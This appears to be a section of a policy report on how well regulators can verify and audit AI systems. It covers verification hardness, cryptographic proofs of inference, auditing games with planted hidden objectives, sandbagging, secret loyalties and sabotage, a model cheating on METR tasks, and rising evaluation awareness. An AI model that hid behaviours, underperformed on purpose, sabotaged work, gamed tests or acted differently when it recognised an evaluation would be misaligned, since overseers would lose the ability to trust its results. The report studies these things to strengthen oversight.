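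Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He concedes that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but argues that a system that rewrites itself may become unsafe at the next change, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether it will. This rules out a verifier that is infallible, complete and reasonably fast, but few regulators need one that good. A regulator who approves one version of a system and inspects it again after each major change needs an acceptable miss rate for that version, not a guarantee for all later ones. The argument would have more force against a system that changed faster than anyone could inspect it.

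### How hard verification is for real networks

Results about how much computation inspection takes are more informative about real networks than Rice's theorem is. Take a network and a simple rule, such as "if the inputs lie in this range, the output stays below 5". Deciding whether any input breaks the rule is NP-complete for the most common kinds of network. Anyone can quickly check an input that supposedly breaks the rule, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem stays hard even when the network has one layer and the rule is very simple.

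More realistic assumptions can make verification harder. Developers often round a network's numbers to save memory. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that for such networks, verifying rules about individual bits is PSPACE-hard, and most experts think PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines encoders, a simplified form of the transformer design behind today's language models. For idealised encoders, no algorithm can always decide whether some input produces a given output. Limiting the input's length makes the problem solvable, but it remains at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Limiting the precision of the numbers, as real computers do, also makes it solvable, but the worst cases are so hard that no fast general method can exist.

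*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even approximating the worst possible output is NP-hard for some networks that are only six units wide and run repeatedly.

All these results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Researchers have built tools that exploit this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year's competition. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a trade-off between complete tools, which always reach an answer eventually but may take exponentially long, and faster tools, which sometimes fail to prove a rule that is true. The competition's standard format expresses rules as linear constraints on a network's numerical inputs and outputs.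 This suits a controller that must keep an aircraft's turn within limits. But nobody has expressed "the model never deceives its user" in this form, so even a tool that could handle the largest language models could not check that rule.

Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant certain flaws that no inspector with realistic computing power can detect.

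### When the system is more capable than the inspector

So far the inspector has lacked time or computing power, but some writers expect a deeper problem once a system is more capable than the people inspecting it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assumes that an overseer must be able to evaluate what it oversees. With a simple system, the main obstacle is secrecy. American courts have used COMPAS, a statistical tool that predicts reoffending, without seeing its method, but any trained reviewer could assess the method if the owner disclosed it. A far more capable system may act for reasons the overseer can't follow, and may recognise an inspection and adapt to it. The inspector could then have the weights and training logs and still not know how the system will behave in use. Rost concludes that disclosure stops working as a remedy once systems become capable enough.

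Rost's evidence is suggestive at best. He rated six oversight arrangements himself, on six criteria. The US medical device regulator had a problem on only one criterion, while the voluntary commitments of frontier developers had problems on all six. But the regulator has decades of experience and the legal power to recall products, while the voluntary commitments have no outside enforcer. Rost acknowledges that weak institutions could explain the difference just as well as the capability of the systems, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

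The argument also threatens a regulator's power to inspect AI systems more than its power to constrain them. Rost points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works. If the law let a regulator stop a system because nobody could show that it was safe, the inspectors' ignorance would be a reason not to release it. The regulator would still need a way to choose which systems to stop, unless it stopped them all.

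One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A student who could never have discovered a proof can often follow it line by line. The hardness results above partly support this reply. If a highly capable system finds an input that makes another model break a rule, a much less capable inspector can run that input and see the rule broken. But the claim that no input breaks the rule generally has no such short demonstration, so it is harder to verify.

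Inspectors can also use AI. An AI assistant that reports a fault can supply evidence that the inspector can check without trusting the assistant. A report of no faults is less useful, because the assistant may have missed a fault or concealed it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any AI able to audit a general system would itself be a general system that needed an auditor. This is a good objection to expecting certainty from a chain of AI auditors. It matters less to inspectors who only want to know the assistant's error rate, which they can estimate by planting faults. An older or narrower model with a longer track record is another option, though an older model may miss more.

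### What cryptography can prove

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove certain claims about a model without revealing its weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the output came from those weights and the stated input. Anyone can check the proof, and a false one has only a negligible chance of passing.

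Producing a proof of a model's computation takes much longer than checking the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over an input of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) takes close to 15 minutes. For a model of about half that size, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an existing system took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response that the same machine had generated in less than a tenth of a second, a slowdown of more than 1,500 times.

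Frontier models are much larger. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered such proofs, and judged them orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use at frontier scale. One company claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. That would be a huge improvement, but Xia and colleagues note that the figure comes from a vendor's blog post that was not peer reviewed.

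It may be enough for an inspector to have proof of a model's test results, rather than of every answer it gives the public. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the auditor first decides what to measure and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor then reveals the test material, and the developer runs the test and proves the score. Because the developer committed to the weights before seeing the questions, it can't tune the model to them or substitute a better-behaved model.

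Liang and colleagues estimate that generating a proof for a 512-token test would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The smaller models also need a one-off commitment that takes two to three and a half minutes. These estimates are sums of times measured separately for parts of the computation, using synthetic inputs, so a complete audit could take longer.

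Even a valid proof is limited in scope. Liang and colleagues warn that theirs supports a claim about one stated property, not a broader guarantee of safety. If the test was too easy, the developer has proved only that the model passed an easy test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) adds that users also need to know that the model answering them is the one that passed, which requires further proofs tied to the same commitment. Xia and colleagues point out that the proof would still pass if a developer chose weights that made a nominally large model function as a much smaller one. A proof about a declared model also cannot show that the company has no undeclared ones.

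Other methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that takes milliseconds but relies on assumptions about how models behave instead of on cryptography alone. In Xia and colleagues' approach, a developer commits to intermediate results while fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose), and trusted hardware later repeats a random sample of the work. This slowed training by 11% to 36%, and an inspector has to trust the hardware.

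If a developer departed from the declared procedure in 1% of its blocks of work, an inspector who checked 300 blocks at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one departure. The developer can't follow the procedure only in the blocks that will be checked, because it has to commit to all of them before it learns which ones the inspector will check.

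## Experiments in which auditors look for a known flaw

The most direct way to estimate how much inspections miss is to plant a flaw in a model, hand the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often they find it.

### How the experiments work

A red team usually trains an ordinary language model to have a flaw, such as flattering its users or underperforming on certain tests. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The red team often also trains the model not to reveal the flaw, because otherwise auditors could just ask about it. A blue team of auditors then has to identify the flaw or pick out the flawed models from a group.

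The experimenters let some auditors see more of the model than others to find out how much access matters. The better experiments also include harmless models, because otherwise an auditor who flagged every model would get a perfect score.

Many auditors rate how suspicious they are of each case instead of giving a verdict. Researchers then often report the AUROC, which is the probability that an auditor is more suspicious of a randomly chosen flawed case than of a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect judgement scores 1.

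### Trading access against queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of what auditors need. Their auditor is a small neural network called a probe, trained on cases with known answers. They varied how far into the model the probe had access, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which was their measure of computing power, and ran each combination 64 times. Combinations that do equally well form a curve, which shows how many extra queries would make up for one less layer of access.

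| | Unfairness | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to this input, or to another one? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Gain from more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First visible layer adds 0.13 to AUROC; each further layer adds 0.01 or less |
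| Gain from more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Clear up to about 100 queries per model, then small | 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 add 0.17 without internals, 0.06 with them |
| Gain from a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Small, except for the tiniest probes | At most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The nature of each question largely explains these results. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's prediction and *a* marks the group, the unfairness gap is

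|average of *f*(*x*) where *a* = 1 − average of *f*(*x*) where *a* = 0|.

Both averages are calculated from outputs, so an auditor who sees only outputs has the right kind of information and mainly needs more of it.

To substitute an answer, the simulated developer looked for a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence, and reported the model's answer to that input instead. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which input produced it, so the probe stayed at chance regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the decision added 0.08 to the AUROC, and access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard.

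To test for lies, the experimenters used conversations in which a user asks whether a statement is true. A separate instruction, hidden from the probe, tells the model to answer honestly or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. On average, probes given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals scored 0.90. Probes given only 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92, and those given 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98.

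The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, though for Mistral extra transcripts could make up for a lack of access to the model's internals. A law that set the required level of access by testing one model could easily require the wrong level for another.

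The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. In one new kind, a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. On these lies, the scores for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Adding more training transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse on new lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that had been told to lie, which doesn't help when a lie has another cause.

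Better training data may solve part of this problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that larger, more varied training data and bigger probes improved the detection of statements that a model believes to be false. On long tasks with many steps, the strongest probes beat text-only monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run. Probes trained mainly on false statements about material given to a model also detected some of the model's false statements about itself. Goyal and colleagues allow for such improvements by describing their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor with given resources could achieve.

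Given these results, regulators and companies could negotiate over what kind of access auditors get. A company that keeps its weights secret, as most do, would lose little by offering more queries instead to an auditor checking for unfairness. More queries would barely help an auditor who suspected the company of substituting answers.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the experiment that most later ones build on. They trained a language model to exploit the mistakes of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues add that access to the weights and training data led to success, and that the team that failed could only send the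 model inputs and read its outputs.

The teams' results are good evidence that skilled people with deep access can find a hidden objective. They are weaker evidence that deep access is necessary, because only one team lacked it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The results alone also can't show how much access to the weights helped compared with access to the training data.

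More games with human auditors would settle these questions slowly, because anyone who has learned the answer can't play again and it is hard to recruit enough experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

An agent that could question the model, search its training data and study its activations found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis, as human auditors sometimes do. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents needed both the tools for studying activations and the search of the training data to succeed. However, Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

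Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the large number of transcripts it produced.

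### Benchmarks for auditing tools

Testing a tool on a single hidden objective can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for one country's interests. The red team planted the behaviours in different ways and trained every model not to disclose its own. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

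The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target model, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool needed only black-box access. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, which often led the target to reproduce material from its training. Tools that examined the target's internals helped with some models but were never the best overall. One of them, which altered activations to make the target more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered model often admitted to faults it didn't have.

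These results seem to conflict with the hidden-objective game, where access to the model's internals was so valuable. The training method accounts for at least part of the difference. Some AuditBench models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with the plain chat window, and none of the twelve raised its success rate by more than about two percentage points. An auditor doesn't know which of these test models a real model most resembles.

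Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. In two thirds of the runs where a simpler version of the text-continuation tool was available, the agent never used it. Sometimes a tool's output distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. In other cases the agent misread a strong clue. For models that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into their code, one tool picked out activations related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A law that grants access to activations will therefore achieve little unless inspectors know how to use them.

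Another approach is to train the model to report on itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made several hundred copies of a model and planted a known behaviour in each. They then trained one small add-on, the adapter, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach this adapter to another model with the same base and ask that model what it has learned. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their own best tool, which would nearly eliminate the adapter's lead.

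The adapter did less well on an open copy of the hidden-objective model. That model had 52 known behaviours, all related to getting high scores from the reward model. It disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and two without, but it never disclosed the objective that connected them. Knowing about 16 bad behaviours might well be enough for a regulator to delay a release, but the regulator still wouldn't know what the model was likely to do in a new situation, because that depends on the objective.

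### When the flaw is made to be hard to find

Governments worry most about models that hide dangerous abilities, so it matters whether auditors can recognise sandbagging, in which a model performs badly on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game with five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

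The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying its prompts and searching activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. The activation searches correctly flagged one sandbagger but also gave false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust the results.

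The blue team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes also improved the harmless ones.

The result is better for inspectors than that score suggests. An inspector can find out whether a model can help make a weapon by giving it a little training on the task and measuring what it can do afterwards, without having to decide whether it was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. But they warn that a model that underperforms unless given a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms strategically. They also tested only tasks with clear right answers.

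Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with up to 32 billion weights to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise. Five standard black-box techniques detected nothing, even when auditors knew that there might be a secret loyalty and what conditions triggered it. When auditors knew whom the model favoured but not the conditions, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, but most techniques still revealed it rarely or never. An automated auditing agent had similar trouble.

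Inspecting the training data worked better than extensive questioning of the finished models, which had found almost nothing. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random examples from each training set and had another AI model rate how worrying each one was. The ratings picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than when they were common. Rarer planted examples would require a much larger sample, but the result still supports letting inspectors sample training data.

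Auditors do much better when nobody has tried to hide the flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and the researcher who normally does this job at Anthropic examined the results. Within two hours he had classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence in his verdict on each saboteur.

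Working alone, the agent clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but the averages and the overall summary obscured them, and the researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The agent would have done better if the harmless models in this game had behaved as well as the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells. But an inspector who receives only a company's summary of an automated audit could miss evidence that the audit found.

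The game shows that the audit can catch open sabotage, but three catches out of three are also too few to establish a low miss rate. If an auditor misses saboteurs at a rate *m*, the chance of catching three in a row is (1 − *m*)<sup>3</sup>, which is still 5% when *m* is 63%.

### Auditing research instead of a model

An inspector may have to judge an AI system by the work it has done inside the company. To test this, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a human expert play a capable, disloyal AI researcher. The expert ran ten new experiments honestly, then repeated them with hidden flaws meant to reverse the main conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged projects. A flaw could be in the design, the code or the presentation of the results.

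Twenty-five auditors examined the projects, usually several each. For each project they had 90 minutes, the full code and logs, help from AI models and permission to run new experiments. Their AUROC was 0.59, not significantly better than chance. On average they fully identified a given flaw only 17% of the time, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws. Finding one flaw did not mean they had found the rest. In one project all five auditors at least partly identified one serious flaw, but none of them noticed the other two.

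Although they couldn't run experiments, the best AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the flaws, but its lead over the humans could be due to chance. People and models found partly different flaws, so combining them should help. Pooling all the human audits of each project raised the identification score, which counts partial answers as half, from 22% to 47%. This assumes that someone could tell the right diagnoses from the wrong ones.

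These auditors may have faced an unusually hard test, because the saboteur was an expert who already knew the honest results, and an AI system in the same position might not know them. But one person did all the sabotage, and a different saboteur might have thought of tricks that were harder to spot.

### Planted flaws and real ones

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that someone planted the flaws. A habit that a red team adds in a short burst of training may be encoded differently from one that develops over months, and researchers disagree about which is easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues think that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, so their models may be too easy to audit. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be too hard to audit, because they trained the models directly to underperform. A model that learned to underperform by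 itself might reason about it in writing, where a monitor could read it, but it might also adapt to resist its auditors.

Planting a flaw can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had released. On a standard test of conversation, these models scored about 86% as well as the original model, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. In a second collection of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge. Testing that tool on damaged models would therefore make it look less effective than it is. Tests could also make it look more effective than it is, because some training methods leave traces in the activations that make the planted behaviour very easy to identify.

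Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model organism still has its general abilities and still sounds like the original. They also suggest training it on pairs of better and worse answers instead of having it imitate examples, and then moving its weights partway back to where they started. If *W*<sub>0</sub> are the original weights and *W*<sub>1</sub> the weights after planting, the repaired model has weights

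(1 − *q*)*W*<sub>0</sub> + *qW*<sub>1</sub>,

where *q* lies between 0 and 1. A small *q* does less damage but also weakens the flaw.

An auditor who misses a planted flaw hasn't necessarily done a bad job, because some models seldom show the flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. Only seven showed the planted behaviour both in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Sheshadri and colleagues had applied a looser check to their main set and found that every model showed its behaviour more than the untrained original did.

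Another answer to the objection is to study flaws that nobody planted. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 models that members of the public had trained further, often for purposes unrelated to safety. Such training can weaken a model's refusals by accident. They measured these side effects with 1,523 test prompts, then trained adapters to make the models report them. The adapters also worked on models and kinds of harm they had not been trained on. This shows that self-reports can reveal accidental changes as well as planted ones. But the researchers knew the right answers only because ordinary tests had found the changes first, so the experiment can't show that adapters would find changes that ordinary tests miss.

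The age and size of the models also make it uncertain whether these results apply to current systems. The classifiers that Goyal and colleagues audited take just five numbers as input, and Llama 3.3 70B is far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. Stronger models may be harder to audit, especially if they recognise an audit. But they also make better auditors, and some auditing tools work better on larger models. Introspection adapters correctly described unfamiliar behaviours 38% of the time in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 77% of the time in one with 14 billion. The Anthropic test on versions of Sonnet 4.5 came closest to testing a current system, but it covered only flaws that nobody had concealed.

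Finally, the auditors in these games know that there is probably something to find. In AuditBench every model has a planted behaviour, so an agent that always names a flaw is not penalised for false alarms. The auditors of the sabotaged research knew that half the projects, on average, were sabotaged. At one cut-off they flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. If only 1% of a company's 10,000 projects were sabotaged and the auditors did equally well, they would flag 51 of the 100 sabotaged projects and 3,069 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 98% of their alarms would be false. The company could not halt 3,000 honest projects to stop 51 sabotaged ones, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the auditors. The auditors could still be useful for choosing which projects to examine more closely.

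## Whether tests and visible reasoning still reveal what a model can do

Inspectors of commercial frontier models have no list of known flaws to check their findings against, because nobody planted the flaws they are looking for. They can test a model's capabilities and behavior, read the reasoning it writes, or use tools that read its activations. During 2026, the tests and the written reasoning became less reliable as models improved. The tools that read activations got better, but they cover only part of what a model does.

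### Time horizons and their ceiling

The best-known measure of general ability is METR's time horizon. METR has people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates success to task length. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

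where METR picks the values of *h* and *b* that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a horizon of ten hours might finish a ten-hour task in minutes, and it fails about half of such tasks.

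METR can estimate *h* well only if the model fails a fair share of the tasks. In February 2026 METR reported that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them has a horizon beyond the longest tasks, where there are few results to fit a curve to. In March METR warned that this was making its results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier ones less.

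In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this time it also calculated the model's time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
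|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

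Suppose a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need no licence under METR's usual rule but would need one under either of the others, so the law would have to specify how to score cheating. Counting it as failure makes sense if the law is about useful work, since a model that cheats hasn't done the task. But under this rule a model that cheats more gets a lower score, and might be exempt from regulation because it cheats. If the law is about hacking, a model that breaks into the grading system has shown some of the ability that worries legislators.

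The law would also need a rule for handling uncertainty. Even under METR's usual scoring, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so a regulator who had to prove that the model was above 24 hours would fail, as would a developer who had to prove that it was below.

METR has since extended the range of tasks its tests cover. Its November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about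 a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

At that rate, making the tasks ten times as long extends a test's useful life by only about a year, because 3.6 × log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 12 months. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate. To learn how hard a month-long task is by timing five people on it, METR has to pay for five months of skilled work.

The new tasks also show how unevenly models perform, which a single figure can hide. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so models are stronger in those areas.

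Results from real work are lower still. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents, working alone, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. This implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate ability because automatically scored tasks tend to be clear-cut, while real work is messy. He is probably right about the gap, although OpenAI's success rates had risen fast, from 23% and 13% in March. A law concerned with AI's effect on research might do better to rely on workplace records than on a benchmark, but those records come from the developer and exist only after its staff have begun using the model.

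Companies already face this problem with their own thresholds. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, so the estimate could not show whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of double speed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Days later Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger the relevant part of its safety policy. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that nobody who had read METR's assessment could be confident of that.

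### Two scores for one model

Test results can also differ widely even when nobody disputes the scoring. When Astra came out, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, gave it two scores on the same test, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan their moves. People can solve all the games.

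ARC Prize tested the same model both times but ran it with different software. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other set-up used features designed by OpenAI that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so that Astra could reuse earlier work. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best score in the standard set-up. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

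A law with a threshold of 80% would therefore cover Astra in one set-up and not in the other. More testing wouldn't settle whether the law applies, because both scores are correct, so legislators would have to choose a set-up. A standard one is fairer for comparing companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard set-up. Part of the apparent improvement came from the software. OpenAI had already found in July that two settings tripled its scores on the benchmark, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

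A test shows only a lower bound on a model's ability, so if the threshold is meant to catch dangerous models, the regulator should test with the strongest set-up that a developer or attacker could plausibly build. But someone may build a stronger one after the test. The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, claim that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If this vendor's claim about its own product is right, a model that a regulator might have placed well below the threshold moved to the top of the scale without any change in its weights. A threshold law would therefore need to require new tests when better software appears, as well as when a developer releases a new model.

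### Tests of behaviour and evaluation awareness

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it obeys a limit on its access, rather than what it can do. The result is useful only if the model behaves much the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this doubtful.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second AI model read the first one's chain of thought and flag remarks about being tested. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, so Anthropic also looks at activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to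 a particular choice it made.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives two sets of figures based on written reasoning. One comes from past coding tasks that OpenAI replayed with simulated tools, and the other from scenarios Apollo Research designed to tempt the model into deception or sabotage. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a third set, from a November study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a safety test with similar real use of the company's coding tool.

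| Measured by | Evidence | Share of cases with evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8%; GPT-6 Astra 9.6% |
| Apollo Research | Written reasoning | GPT-5.5 27.7%; GPT-6 Astra 41.1%, or 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting |
| Hsu and Arnesen | Written reasoning | Six OpenAI models: 57.0% to 83.7% in tests; 4.6% to 23.5% in real use |
| Anthropic | Activations | Claude Opus 5 32%; Mythos 5.1 35%; Opus 5.5 36%; Mythos 5.2 43% |

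The rows are not comparable because their tests and criteria differ, but in rows that cover both older and newer models, the newer ones show more evaluation awareness. According to Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

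The figures for real use in Hsu and Arnesen's study show how often a model doing real work wrongly wrote that it was in a test. If models suspected a test equally often in tests and in real use, tests would still be informative, because the models would have no reason to behave differently. The large difference between the two rates should worry an inspector.
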